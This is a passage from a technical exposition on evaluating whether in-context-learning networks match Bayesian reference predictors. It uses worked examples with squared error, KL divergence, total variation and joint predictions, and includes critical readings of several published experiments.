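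With a slope of 1.5, both predictors have an expected squared error of 0.50, but A is 0.10, twice its value under the prior. An experimenter who compared only the losses would wrongly conclude that the network matched the reference.

In general, let $g$ be the mean of $y$ given the prompt under the distribution used for testing. Then

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}\big[(f-g)^2\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[(m-g)^2\big].$$

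Excess error shows which predictor is nearer to the new optimum, and agreement shows how far apart they are.

Raventós and colleagues compared their networks with two references, ridge regression and the list predictor, which is the reference for the finite task prior. On regression vectors missing from the training list, networks trained on long lists had much lower error than the list predictor because their predictions had departed from it. The researchers therefore measured agreement with both references on both listed and new tasks. Agreement with the list predictor on listed tasks, and with ridge regression on new ones, duplicates the losses. The other two measurements, agreement with ridge regression on listed tasks and with the list predictor on new ones, provide information that can't be obtained by comparing losses.

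### Noise and pairing

Even when Δ and A are equal, A is much easier to estimate. On a single prompt, the difference in squared error is $(f-m)^2+2(f-m)(m-y)$. The second term averages to zero but varies with the outcome, whereas A does not depend on the outcome. Scoring the two predictors on separate sets of prompts makes the estimate of Δ noisier still, because each average then contains the full variation in $(y-m)^2$, most of which would cancel on shared prompts.

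The table gives the number of test prompts needed for a standard error of 10% of the true value. One network repeats $y_1$, and the other predicts $0.82\,y_1$, which is ten times closer to the reference.

| Network's prediction | True Δ and A | Agreement | Loss difference, same prompts | Loss difference, separate prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | 0.05 | 200 | 3,800 | 36,200 for each predictor |
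| $0.82\,y_1$ | 0.0005 | 200 | about 360,000 | about 324 million for each predictor |

The advantage is therefore greater for better networks. Anyone who compares losses should score both predictors on the same prompts and subtract the losses before averaging, as Feder and Urbanke do. Predictions at different points of one sequence share a slope and many examples, so their errors are correlated, and the standard error should come from the variation between sequences.

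Agreement has one weakness that losses do not, which is that it takes the reference for granted. If the reference had the halved ridge penalty tried in the previous section, it would predict $0.889\,y_1$. For a network that correctly predicted $0.8\,y_1$, agreement would be 0.0099, which looks like a small failure of the network. Only the excess error, −0.0099, would reveal the faulty reference, because now the network is the conditional mean and the identity applies with the roles reversed.

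### One average or a curve

Lin and Lee (2024), in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, point out that the usual training loss averages over separate problems, one for each prompt length. A flexible enough network can solve each problem independently. It can also do well on most lengths and badly on a few, which a single average may hide.

When every input is 1 and the prompt contains $n$ examples, least squares predicts the sum of the outputs divided by $n$, while the reference divides the sum by $n+0.25$. The mean squared difference between the two predictions is $0.0625/(n(n+0.25))$.

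| Examples in prompt | Agreement | Reference's expected loss | Agreement as a share of that loss | Agreement as a share of posterior variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0500 | 0.450 | 11% | 25% |
| 2 | 0.0139 | 0.361 | 3.8% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 0.0037 | 0.309 | 1.2% | 6.3% |
| 16 | 0.0002 | 0.265 | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| Average over 1 to 16 | 0.0052 | 0.298 | 1.8% | 11% |

Least squares ignores the prior, yet its average loss is within 1.8% of the optimum. With one example, where the prior matters most, its excess loss is 11%. Extending the test to 40 examples would reduce the average agreement to about 0.002 without changing the predictor. Feder and Urbanke therefore warn against inferring Bayesian behaviour from good average loss alone.

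The long prompts improve the average because almost any sensible method gives the same answer on them. One experiment in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* uses noiseless tasks with ten coefficients. The first is 3 or −3 with equal probability, and the other nine are drawn from a standard normal distribution. By the tenth example the reference's error has fallen to zero, so any method that solves the equations correctly must agree with it. The transformer's error curve almost coincides with the reference's on shorter prompts too, which is the informative result. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) addresses the problem by averaging some of its comparisons only over prompts with fewer examples than coefficients.

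Prompt length also affects which abilities are tested. Wakayama and Suzuki trained a transformer on a mixture of linear and non-linear regression tasks and compared it with two Bayesian predictors, one of which was given the task family. About three examples were often enough to identify the family, after which the two Bayesian predictors gave nearly the same predictions. Wakayama and Suzuki conclude that short prompts mainly test whether a network can recognise the family, and that longer prompts also test learning within it.

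When tasks are drawn from the prior, the Bayesian reference's expected error never rises as independent examples accumulate, but it can rise on one fixed kind of task. Lin and Lee analyse cases in which the first few examples favour the wrong group of tasks, so error increases before further examples correct it. An initial rise on a hand-picked task is therefore compatible with exact Bayesian prediction.

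### What counts as small

Raventós and colleagues divide the squared difference by the number of coefficients, D, and average over prompt lengths. Dividing by D makes sense in their experiment because the coefficients and inputs have variance 1, so the noise-free output has variance D. A network that always predicts zero then has a normalised squared distance of 1 from the true function at any dimension. If an experimenter has already scaled the coefficients so that the output has variance 1, dividing by D would make every error look D times smaller than it is.

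Akyürek and colleagues report that, on noise-free problems with eight coefficients, their transformer's normalised squared difference from least squares was below 0.01 for almost any number of examples, or below 0.08 in the original units. Without noise, the version of least squares that picks the smallest coefficients is also the Bayesian answer for their prior. After seven examples, a difference of 0.08 is small compared with the Bayesian answer's own expected squared error of 1. After eight examples, the Bayesian answer is exact, so the same difference would be entirely avoidable error.

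Dividing by the variance of the outcomes has a similar drawback, because that variance stays the same while the uncertainty about the task shrinks. If a network is off by 0.1 on every prompt in the slope example, A is 0.01 at every length. This is always 0.8% of the outcome variance of 1.25, but it is 5% of the posterior variance of the slope after one example and 65% after sixteen. Dividing by the posterior variance better measures how well a network uses its evidence, but the ratio becomes useless when that variance approaches zero, because even rounding errors then produce very large values. It is safest to publish the raw values along with whatever ratio the argument relies on.

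The candidate algorithm closest to a network may still predict differently from it. Of the methods that Akyürek and colleagues compared with their one-layer transformers, a single step of gradient descent was the closest, but they report that it was still a poor match in absolute terms.

Testing on more prompts measures one set of weights more precisely but doesn't reduce variation between training runs. For example, Feder and Urbanke trained two two-layer transformers on their secret-code task, and the final losses differed by 0.009 bits per symbol. A claim about a training method needs several runs from different random starting points, with agreement computed for each run before averaging. If one run predicts 0.7 and another predicts 0.9 where the reference predicts 0.8, each has a squared difference of 0.01. Averaging the predictions first would give 0.8 and a squared difference of zero,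 even though neither network matched the reference.

### Recovering the weights a network implies

A single number for agreement doesn't show in which direction a network errs. In linear regression it is possible to find out more by asking what coefficients the network appears to be using. Akyürek and colleagues keep the examples in the prompt fixed, vary only the new input, and record the prediction for each one. They then find the coefficients that best reproduce those predictions:

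$$w_f=\arg\min_{w}\sum_i\big(f(x_i)-w^\top x_i\big)^2 .$$

Suppose there are two coefficients, and the network predicts 0.8 at the input (1, 0) and 0.1 at (0, 1), which implies coefficients of 0.8 and 0.1. If the network follows a linear rule, it should predict 0.9 at a third input, (1, 1). If it predicts 1.2 instead, no pair of coefficients fits all three predictions. The least-squares fit is 0.9 and 0.2, which misses each prediction by 0.1. With only as many queries as coefficients, the fit would always be perfect, and this inconsistency would go undetected.

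*In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* applies the method to its ten-coefficient mixture, with 20 queries per prompt. The recovered coefficients are almost identical to the mixture's exact posterior mean at every prompt length. This is stronger evidence of agreement than matching error curves, because two predictors can make errors of the same size in different directions.

When the inputs come from a standard normal distribution, the two kinds of comparison are closely related. Let $\hat w$ be the posterior mean of the coefficients and $r(x)$ the part of the network's prediction that the best linear fit leaves over. Then, on a given prompt,

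$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f-m)^2\big]=\lVert w_f-\hat w\rVert^2+\mathbb{E}\big[r(x)^2\big].$$

The distance between coefficients leaves out the last term. After the observation (1, 1), for example, a network might predict $0.8x+0.1(x^2-1)$. Its implied slope is exactly the correct 0.8, but its mean squared difference from the reference is 0.02. The linear fit still looks good because it accounts for 97% of the network's mean squared prediction.

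Akyürek and colleagues found some curvature of this kind. Their transformer closely matched least squares in both predictions and implied coefficients, but when there were fewer examples than coefficients, its predictions were not fully linear in the new input. They became more linear as the number of examples grew. The researchers conclude that the network, unlike exact least squares or ridge regression, was not limited to purely linear rules.

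A poor linear fit is evidence against the network only if the exact Bayesian predictor is linear. In one of Lin and Lee's illustrations, tasks with slopes near 1 have inputs centred on 1, and tasks with slopes near −1 have inputs centred on −1, so the new input is evidence about the slope. With no examples, the exact Bayesian prediction is close to 1 at both $x=1$ and $x=-1$. The best straight line through the origin is therefore flat, so an experimenter who recovered a slope of zero would learn almost nothing about the predictor.

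### A distance with its own yardstick

*Universal priors* (Cannella, Teh et al., 2026) compares a transformer's distance from its reference with the reference's distance from a better-informed predictor. The problem comes from empirical Bayes, a branch of statistics in which the prior is unknown and must be inferred from the data. The input is a list of counts, such as the number of accidents each of several hundred drivers had in a year. Each count follows a Poisson distribution with its own hidden mean, and the hidden means are all drawn from a common prior G. The task is to estimate every hidden mean without knowing G.

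The oracle estimator uses the true G and estimates each hidden mean by its posterior mean given that mean's own count. An estimator's *regret* is its expected squared error minus the oracle's. By the identity above, this equals the estimator's mean squared distance from the oracle. The reference, the hierarchical Bayes estimator, has only a prior over possible distributions G. It averages the oracle estimates for these distributions, weighted by the posterior probability of each G given all the counts.

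To make this reference computable, Cannella and colleagues used short lists of 2, 5 or 10 equally likely distributions. For each list length, they generated 2,000 lists and kept those on which the reference had the highest average regret. This selection matters because on an easy list, G would quickly become clear from the counts. The reference would then nearly match the oracle, and a network's agreement with the reference would be little evidence of how it handles uncertainty over G. They trained a transformer only on the chosen distributions, taking them in turn, for 200,000 steps with 200 batches of counts at each step.

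Cannella and colleagues plot the reference's regret beside the transformer's mean squared distance from the reference. Averaged over the distributions on the list, the two add up to the transformer's regret, because the reference is the mean of the oracle's answer given all the counts, so the cross term vanishes again. If the distance were a tenth of the reference's regret, for instance, ten-elevenths of the transformer's regret would come from ignorance of G that no estimator could avoid. They conclude that the transformers approximate the hierarchical estimator. Their main theorem concerns a much richer prior over distributions, for which the exact estimator is hard to compute. They assume that the approximation also holds for that prior.

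Cannella and colleagues also tested the transformers on more counts than in training. Like the networks without position information described earlier, these transformers cannot count repetitions. Under the paper's model of how they handle longer inputs, repeating the whole input leaves the estimates unchanged, whereas an exact Bayesian would treat the repeated counts as further evidence about G. Under this model, a transformer that had learned the reference perfectly at length $n$ would, at length $n'$, behave as if it had raised the likelihood to the power $n/n'$. With twice as many counts as in training, each count would get half the weight it should. The researchers measured the transformers' squared distance from estimators that use various powers, and the results supported a power of about $n/n'$, though with larger error bars for the lists of 5 and 10.

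## Predictive likelihood and distances between whole distributions

A network can match the reference's mean on every prompt and still be badly wrong about the uncertainty. In the one-observation regression example, the reference's prediction for a second output at $x=1$ is a normal distribution with mean 0.8 and variance 0.45. Suppose a network predicts a mean of 0.8 but a variance of 0.25, because it accounts for the noise but not for uncertainty about the slope. Its excess squared error is zero, but its 90% interval, from −0.02 to 1.62, contains the output only 78% of the time.

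Comparing means and variances may not be enough to tell two different predictions apart. With an empty prompt, a standard normal prior on the slope gives a normal prediction at $x=1$ with mean 0 and variance 1.25. A list containing only the slopes −1 and +1 gives a prediction with two humps, around −1 and +1. It also has mean 0 and variance 1.25, but its density at 0 is 0.11, compared with 0.36 for the single normal.

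### The log-loss gap

The *log predictive likelihood* of an outcome $y$ is $\log q(y\mid c)$, the log loss with its sign reversed. If $y$ is continuous, $q$ is a probability density. Natural logarithms give nats and base-2 logarithms give bits, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference $p$ to the network $q$, written $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, is 0.106 nats for the network with variance 0.25. A network that predicts the single normal when the two-slope list is correct has a divergence of 0.17 nats.

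Let $t(y\mid c)$ be the true distribution of the outcome on the test prompts. Adding and subtracting $\log t$ splits the expected difference in log loss on one prompt into two divergences:

$$\sum_y t\log\frac{p}{q}\;=\;\sum_y t\log\frac{t}{q}-\sum_y t\log\frac{t}{p}\;=\;\mathrm{KL}(t\,\|\,q)-\mathrm{KL}(t\,\|\,p).$$

If the hidden parameters of the test sequences come from the task prior, $t$ equals $p$ by Bayes' rule. The last term is then zero, so, as in the first section, the log-loss gap averaged over prompts equals the expected $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ and cannot be negative.

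If the experimenter fixes some of the parameters, $t$ generally differs from $p$ and the gap can have either sign. Suppose the prior on a coin's bias is uniform, but every test coin is fair. After one head, the reference predicts another with probability 2/3. A network that predicts 0.6 is closer to the true probability of 1/2, and its expected loss is 0.056 bits lower than the reference's. If the coins were drawn from the prior, the network's expected loss would be 0.014 bits higher than the reference's.

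Sampling error can also make a measured gap negative. For one coin-predicting transformer, Feder and Urbanke estimated a total gap of −0.0002 ± 0.0014 bits over 256 predictions. Comparing the two distributions directly gave a small positive divergence with an error of about 3%. As with squared error, the direct comparison avoids the noise in the outcomes.

Training minimises $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, which is infinite if the network $q$ gives zero probability to an outcome that is possible under the reference $p$. The reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, is infinite if $q$ gives any probability to an outcome that is impossible under $p$.

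### Entropy error, total variation and calibration

Papers often report other measures instead of the divergence or alongside it. *Entropy*, $-\sum_y q\log q$, measures how spread out a prediction is, and the entropy error is the absolute difference between the network's entropy and the reference's. *Total variation* is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, which equals the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. A network is *calibrated* if outcomes it gives a 10% probability occur 10% of the time, and likewise for every other probability.

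The table shows how differently these measures score the same mistakes. It assumes 20 symbols, with a reference probability of zero for ten of them and 0.1 for each of the other ten.

| Network's prediction | Total variation | KL from reference (bits) | Entropy error (bits) | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five possible symbols 5% too likely, five 5% too unlikely | 0.025 | 0.0018 | 0.0018 | off by 0.5 points |
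| 0.1% of the probability spread over the ruled-out symbols | 0.001 | 0.0014 | 0.0114 | off by 0.01 points |
| All 20 symbols equally likely | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | perfect |
| The ten ruled-out symbols equally likely | 1 | infinite | 0 | off by 10 points |

Entropy doesn't depend on which symbols receive the probability, so the worst network in the table has no entropy error. Total variation is not very sensitive to errors on rare events. If a network gives zero probability to an event that happens one time in a thousand, total variation rises by only 0.001, while the divergence becomes infinite. Calibration doesn't measure how much a network has learned from its prompt, since a network that ignores the prompt and always predicts the long-run frequencies is perfectly calibrated.

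The same is true of intervals for continuous outcomes. In the regression example, a network that ignored its one observation would give a 90% interval 3.68 wide at $x=1$. The reference's interval is 2.21 wide, and both contain the output 90% of the time. A benchmark therefore needs to report width together with coverage.

Averaging a quantity over prompts before comparing it with the reference can hide errors. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification*, trained transformers on linear regression with an unknown noise level. The networks output a mean and a standard deviation, and training minimized the log loss of the corresponding normal distribution. The exact variance is the posterior variance of the function's value plus the posterior mean of the noise variance. On tasks like those in training,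 the transformers' average standard deviation was close to the reference's at each prompt length.

This agreement is weaker than it looks because errors on different prompts can cancel. Suppose the reference's standard deviation is 0.5 on half the prompts and 1.5 on the other half. A network that always reports 1 matches the average standard deviation exactly, but its average divergence from the reference is 0.27 nats even if all its predicted means are correct. Averaging the absolute differences between the standard deviations on each prompt would reveal the problem.

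A mismatch between averages, however, does prove that individual predictions differ. Liu and colleagues found such mismatches when they raised the typical noise level from 1 to 2 or 4. The reference started from the wrong prior but became more accurate as examples accumulated, while the transformers' predictions departed from the reference's. The gap was smaller for a network trained on 65,536 tasks than for one trained on 4,096. Liu and colleagues conclude that a near-optimal loss in training conditions doesn't show that a transformer performs Bayesian inference. The test was severe, though, because a noise level of 2 or more has a probability below one in a million under their training prior, so the networks had almost certainly never been trained on one.

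### Several future observations at once

A predictor can give the correct distribution for each future observation and still get their joint distribution wrong. After the observation (1, 1), further outputs at $x=1$ are correlated because they share one unknown slope. The average of 100 of them has variance 0.2 + 0.25/100 = 0.2025. A forecaster who treated them as independent would calculate a variance of 0.45/100 = 0.0045. They would therefore expect the average to fall within about 0.13 of 0.8, but it is often 0.5 away.

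*From Predictions to Decisions* (2021) calls a prediction for one input *marginal* and a prediction for several inputs together *joint*. *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with a bag of coins whose biases are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Before any tosses, each coin's chance of heads is ½, so a forecaster who always says ½ has the best possible expected score on a single toss. But two tosses of the same coin both land heads with probability 1/3, while the forecaster's predictions imply 1/4. A forecaster who keeps saying ½ after seeing tosses never learns which coins to choose to get more heads.

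Scoring joint predictions does not always expose this failure. If an experimenter draws ten coins at random from a million, the chance that any coin comes up twice is about 1 in 22,000, and without repeats the independent forecast is correct. Tossing a single coin ten times exposes the failure, but gives a perfect score to a forecaster who thinks that all coins share one bias. Osband and colleagues therefore draw two inputs at random and choose all ten test inputs from that pair, a method they call dyadic sampling. In logistic regression with five or more input dimensions, even 10,000 ordinary test inputs separated the exact predictor from a constant ½ by less than a factor of two, while dyadic sampling distinguished them with ten. Osband and colleagues acknowledge that a predictor could still pass this test and fail on larger groups of inputs.

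The problem also occurs in practice. *The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) found that some popular Bayesian deep-learning methods did poorly on joint predictions even when their marginal predictions were accurate, and that joint accuracy determined performance in decision tasks. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) proves that a low marginal log loss does not guarantee good decisions, whereas a sufficiently low joint log loss does. These studies concern networks that learn by changing their weights, but the same probability argument applies to a network that learns from its prompt.

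A network that predicts one observation at a time has a joint distribution too. The experimenter can feed each outcome back into the prompt and multiply the successive probabilities:

$$q(y_1,\dots,y_n)=\prod_{i=1}^n q(y_i\mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}).$$

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the divergence between the two joint distributions is the sum of the expected one-step divergences. If a network is exact on every prompt, its joint predictions are also exact. If its expected divergence is 0.01 bits at each step, the total after 256 steps is 2.56 bits, or a factor of about six in the probability of a typical sequence.

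One-step scores mislead when they cover only some of the prompts. Suppose a coin's bias is 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability. A network that always predicts ½ is exact on the empty prompt, but its joint divergence over two tosses is 0.096 bits. Scoring its prediction for the second toss with the first toss in the prompt would reveal the whole error. Multiplying predictions for both tosses made from the empty prompt would not, in general, give a network's joint distribution.

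### Permutations of 20 symbols

Agarwal and colleagues used entropy error as their main measure, along with divergence and total variation. They chose tasks, which they call "Bayesian wind tunnels", with far too many possible sequences to memorise. In the best known task, each sequence has its own random permutation of 20 symbols, which pairs every input symbol with a different output symbol. The network is given some of the pairs and must predict the output for the next input.

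The reference follows from counting. At step $k$ the prompt contains $k-1$ pairs with different inputs. They leave $20-k+1$ outputs unused, and $(20-k+1)!$ permutations agree with the prompt, all equally likely. Fixing the new input's output to any particular unused symbol leaves $(20-k)!$ of them. Each unused symbol therefore has probability

$$\frac{(20-k)!}{(20-k+1)!}=\frac{1}{20-k+1},$$

and the entropy is $\log_2(20-k+1)$ bits. It falls from 4.32 bits at the first step to 3.32 at the eleventh and 1 at the nineteenth. The paper describes this as a staircase that drops by one bit with each pair, but the first drop is only 0.07 bits, and a full bit disappears only when two possibilities become one.

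The transformer had six layers and 2.67 million parameters, and trained for 150,000 steps with 64 new permutations in each. On 2,000 new permutations, its average entropy error was 0.003 bits. This is a close match, but the error is several orders of magnitude larger than the numerical noise of single-precision arithmetic, not smaller as Agarwal and colleagues describe it.

They also trained three other networks, Mamba, an LSTM and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), on this task and on a hidden Markov task. Mamba and the LSTM are both recurrent, but Mamba's memory updates depend more flexibly on the input. The MLP receives the whole prompt at once and has neither memory nor attention. The table gives the average entropy errors in bits.

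| Network | Permutations | Hidden Markov models |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 |
| MLP | 1.85 | 0.40 |

The MLP's result helps clarify whether test inputs repeated within a sequence. The paper describes them as never repeating, but its results distinguish new inputs from repeated ones. If inputs never repeated, a predictor that gave all 20 symbols equal probability at all 19 steps would have an average entropy error of 1.11 bits. If inputs were drawn with replacement, the reference would sometimes assign all its probability to one symbol, and the same predictor's error would be 1.85 bits, exactly the MLP's figure. The tests therefore probably included repeats, and the MLP learned almost nothing from its prompts.

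### What ruling out memorisation proves

Agarwal and colleagues argue that the transformer must be inferring its answers, because it can't have stored them. Training used at most ten million of the 20! (about 2.4 × 10¹⁸) permutations, which does rule out a lookup table of permutations.

It doesn't exclude a much simpler procedure, which repeats the earlier output if the input has appeared before and otherwise divides the probability equally among the unused outputs. This rule matches the reference on every prompt without representing a permutation or a probability distribution over permutations. For new inputs, it needs only the set of outputs already used, not the input that went with each one. Agarwal and colleagues say the LSTM succeeds because a fixed-size record of the outputs seen so far is enough, which fits this explanation.

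In their defence, their claim concerns only the input-output function, which the exclusion rule reproduces exactly. They also restrict the claim to tasks of this kind, in which evidence eliminates possibilities or updates a belief step by step. But the permutation task can't distinguish a network with a general capacity for weighing hypotheses from one that has learned to cross off symbols.

*Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026), a later paper by two of the same researchers, makes that distinction. Its experiment uses 16 symbols, numbered 0 to 15. Half of the sequences use an arbitrary permutation, and the other half use a rotation, which adds the same hidden number to every input and wraps around after 15. There are only 16 rotations, so three input-output pairs that fit one of them make a rotation 210 times as probable as an arbitrary permutation. The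 reference then puts nearly all its probability on one output, with an entropy of 0.056 bits. The exclusion rule still spreads the probability over 13 outputs, with an entropy of 3.7 bits.

When each number always had the same token, a transformer with 2.8 million parameters came within 0.12 bits of the reference's entropy on average, and one with 25 million came within 0.008. Another version of the task relabelled the symbols at random for every sequence and put a key to the labels at the start of the prompt. The small transformer's average error was then 1.28 bits, and a transformer with 316 million parameters still had an error of 1.17. If half the test sequences are rotations, the exclusion rule alone would have an error of about 1.27 bits. The small network had evidently learned only that rule, as Dalal and colleagues also conclude, and a network with the same limitation would have looked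 perfectly Bayesian on the original permutation task.

Relabelling was not an obstacle in itself. The researchers replaced rotations with permutations that swap symbols in pairs, so if A leads to B, B leads to A. A network can detect this pattern without doing arithmetic on the labels. The small transformer's entropy error was 0.009 bits, even though the labels changed with every sequence.

### Hidden Markov models

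In Agarwal and colleagues' hidden Markov task, each sequence has its own model with five hidden states, five observable symbols, and random transition and observation probabilities. The network reads these probabilities at the start of the prompt, so only the hidden states are unknown, and the forward recursion gives the exact answer. The paper is unclear about what the network predicts, describing it as the next observation in one passage and the current hidden state in another.

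The main transformer was trained on sequences of 20 predictions. Its average entropy error was 0.000075 bits at that length, 0.0125 bits at 30 predictions and 0.0288 bits at 50. Agarwal and colleagues say the error grows smoothly, with no break at the end of the training range, and take this as strong evidence for a general step-by-step algorithm.

The averages suggest a sharper change. For a network that reads from left to right, the first 20 predictions don't depend on the sequence's total length. The average error must therefore be about 0.037 bits at steps 21 to 30, roughly 500 times its value within the training range, and 0.053 bits at steps 31 to 50. These errors are still far below the MLP's 0.40 bits, and the curve may well have no jump, but the network's precision within the training range doesn't extend to longer sequences.

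That precision also depends on the details of training. The transformer in the comparison table has an error of 0.049 bits at the training length, about 650 times that of the main transformer. The paper calls it a smaller network but lists 2.7 million parameters for it and 2.68 million for the main one. The main transformer's stated dimensions, nine layers of width 256, would normally give about seven million. Five runs of the main experiment from different random starting points gave nearly the same errors, so chance in training is unlikely to explain the gap between the two transformers.

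### Checking divergence against total variation

Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that different distributions can have the same entropy. To confirm the match, they report the average KL divergence and total variation over 2,000 test sequences. A theorem known as Pinsker's inequality provides a check on these numbers. With the divergence in nats,

$$\mathrm{TV}\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}} .$$

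The inequality holds for every prompt. It holds for the averages too, because the average of square roots is never greater than the square root of the average.

| Task | Reported KL (nats) | Largest possible total variation | Reported total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutations, new inputs | 0.00082 | 0.020 | 0.027 |
| Hidden Markov models | 0.00011 | 0.0074 | 0.018 |

Both reported values of total variation are too high for the reported divergences, and the current version of the paper still contains them. Some researchers define total variation without the factor of one half. That convention would double the limits to 0.040 for permutations and 0.015 for hidden Markov models, which would resolve the discrepancy only for permutations. If the total variations are correct under the usual definition, the average divergences must be at least 0.0015 nats for permutations and 0.00065 nats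 for hidden Markov models, about two and six times the printed values.

The direction the paper gives for the divergence, from the network to the reference, is also a problem. A transformer's output layer normally gives every symbol some positive probability, including symbols that the reference rules out, so the divergence in that direction would be infinite on the permutation task. The researchers may have computed the opposite direction or adjusted the probabilities before comparing them. The conflict in the table would remain in either direction, because total variation is symmetric and Pinsker's inequality applies both ways.

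The predictions are still close. A total variation of 0.027 means that, on average, the probabilities that the network and the reference assign to any event differ by at most 2.7 percentage points. But these problems weaken the paper's description of the match as exact, and the divergences should not serve as a standard for other networks until someone recomputes them.

### Continuous outcomes

For continuous outcomes, networks usually divide the range into bins and predict a probability for each. Agarwal and colleagues used 41 bins between −5 and 5 for their regression task. A four-layer transformer with 857,000 parameters had an average divergence of 0.034 nats from the reference, compared with 0.22 nats for an MLP of similar size. The transformer's divergence was still about 40 times the divergence they report for permutations.

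Binning introduces error even when every bin has exactly the right probability. For the normal distribution with variance 0.45 in the regression example, replacing the smooth curve with 41 flat steps produces a total variation distance of about 0.036. A fair test therefore compares the network's probability for each bin with the reference's. It also needs a stated rule for outcomes outside the bins' range. Agarwal and colleagues state that their bins cover more than 99.9% of the probability, but under the prior they describe, about 1.5% of outputs lie below −5 or above 5.

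Kang, Lee and Cheng (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context*, analyse these errors for Gaussian process regression, which extends the linear example to a prior over curves. They prove that a transformer's weights can be set so that its total variation distance from the exact prediction is below the sum of four terms. The first term shrinks exponentially with the number of attention layers, and the second shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of bins. The third is the error of the final layers, which turn a mean and a variance into bin probabilities, and the fourth is the probability outside the range.

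Depth matters because each layer in the construction performs one step of an iterative calculation. With the single observation (1, 1), the posterior mean of the slope solves $1.25u=1$. The calculation starts from $u=0$, and each layer adds to $u$ a fraction, say half, of the remaining discrepancy $1-1.25u$. The first three layers give 0.5, 0.69 and 0.76, which approach the exact solution, 0.8. A parallel calculation gives the variance.

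The construction also explains why such a network can fail on longer prompts. With four observations at $x=1$ whose outputs average 1, the equation becomes $4.25u=4$. Adding half the discrepancy now overshoots, and the error grows by an eighth at every layer. The largest safe step shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of examples, so weights tuned to short prompts can produce very wrong predictions on long ones. Standard transformers avoid this instability by dividing the attention weights by their sum.

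Experiments agreed with the analysis. Kang and colleagues trained networks on 64 to 128 examples and tested them on 40 to 200. Outside the training range, total variation rose steeply in networks without normalised attention but stayed stable in networks with it. Further tests with up to 1,024 examples measured the coverage and width of 90% intervals. Adding layers and training on a wider range of lengths improved the results, but each network's error still grew with the number of examples.

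The theorem shows only that suitable weights exist. In the experiments, networks with an architecture modelled on the construction learned their own weights, and depth, bins and normalisation had the predicted effects. Kang and colleagues leave open whether standard transformers learn the same calculation through ordinary training.

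## Separating Bayesian prediction from algorithms that nearly match it

In the original permutation task, a rule that only crosses off used symbols matches the reference on every prompt, so separating the two required a different task. Linear regression has a milder form of this problem. Ridge regression is the exact Bayesian method for a normal prior, but least squares, gradient descent and simple lookup can come very close to it on ordinary prompts. These are *near-equivalent algorithms*, procedures other than the reference that make almost the same predictions on the test prompts. If a neural predictor is a small distance from the reference, that is evidence for all of them as well as for ridge regression.

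### Six rules and one prompt

Take the slope example again, with its standard normal prior and noise variance of 0.25. After the observation (1, 1), the Bayesian slope is 0.8. Gradient descent can reach the same number without any prior. It starts from a slope of zero and moves in the direction that reduces half the squared error. One step at learning rate η gives

$$w=\eta\,xy .$$

With η = 0.8, the gradient step gives 0.8, exactly the Bayesian answer. Ridge regression and the gradient step both give 0.8y for every y observed at x = 1, so one-example prompts with all inputs set to 1 can't distinguish them. After the observation (2, 2), however, ridge regression gives 4/4.25 = 0.941, while the gradient step gives 0.8 × 4 = 3.2.

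Other rules can also nearly match the Bayesian predictions. Suppose a network has memorised two slopes, −0.8 and 0.8. It might average them, weighted by posterior probability, which is the exact method for the finite task prior, or it might pick the slope that fits best. The table gives each rule's estimate of the slope from a single observation.

| Rule | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (1, 3) | (0.2, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
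| Ridge regression, penalty 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 2.40 | 0.14 |
| Least squares | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| One gradient step, rate 0.8 | 0.80 | 3.20 | 2.40 | 0.03 |
| Fifteen gradient steps, rate 0.1 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 2.38 | 0.06 |
| Average over the listed slopes | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Nearest listed slope | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

On the first prompt, five of the six rules agree to within 0.01. The second prompt distinguishes the single gradient step from the other rules, and the third separates the rules that use the list from those that don't. The last prompt separates averaging from lookup because it provides only weak evidence. The observation barely favours one listed slope over the other, but lookup still uses only the better one. The fifteen small steps are an example of early stopping, in which gradient descent halts before it has fully fitted the data. This rule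 is much harder to distinguish from ridge regression than the single step is, because early stopping, like ridge regression, pulls the estimate towards zero.

### Choosing prompts that separate the rules

Before testing any network, an experimenter can find prompts on which the Bayesian predictor and its rivals disagree. The experimenter programs every rival, draws a large pool of prompts from the training distribution, and computes each rule's predictions. For each pair of rules, the experimenter ranks the prompts by how far apart the predictions are, then tests the network on the top-ranked prompts as well as an ordinary sample. The Bayesian reference remains optimal on the selected prompts, as explained earlier, because the selection uses only what is visible in them, so scores can still be measured against it. It is best to use prompts from the training distribution where possible, because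 a network may do badly on unfamiliar inputs whatever rule it follows elsewhere.

The prompts that best separate two algorithms depend on which algorithms are being compared. For one example at input x and a query at 1, the mean squared difference between least squares and ridge regression is 0.0625/(x²(x² + 0.25)), which is 5.4 at x = 0.2, 0.05 at x = 1 and 0.004 at x = 2. The mean squared difference between the single gradient step and ridge regression is 0.08 at x = 0.2, zero at x = 1 and 5.4 at x = 2. A test with only large inputs would therefore fail to distinguish least squares from ridge regression, and a test with only small inputs would barely distinguish the gradient step from ridge regression.

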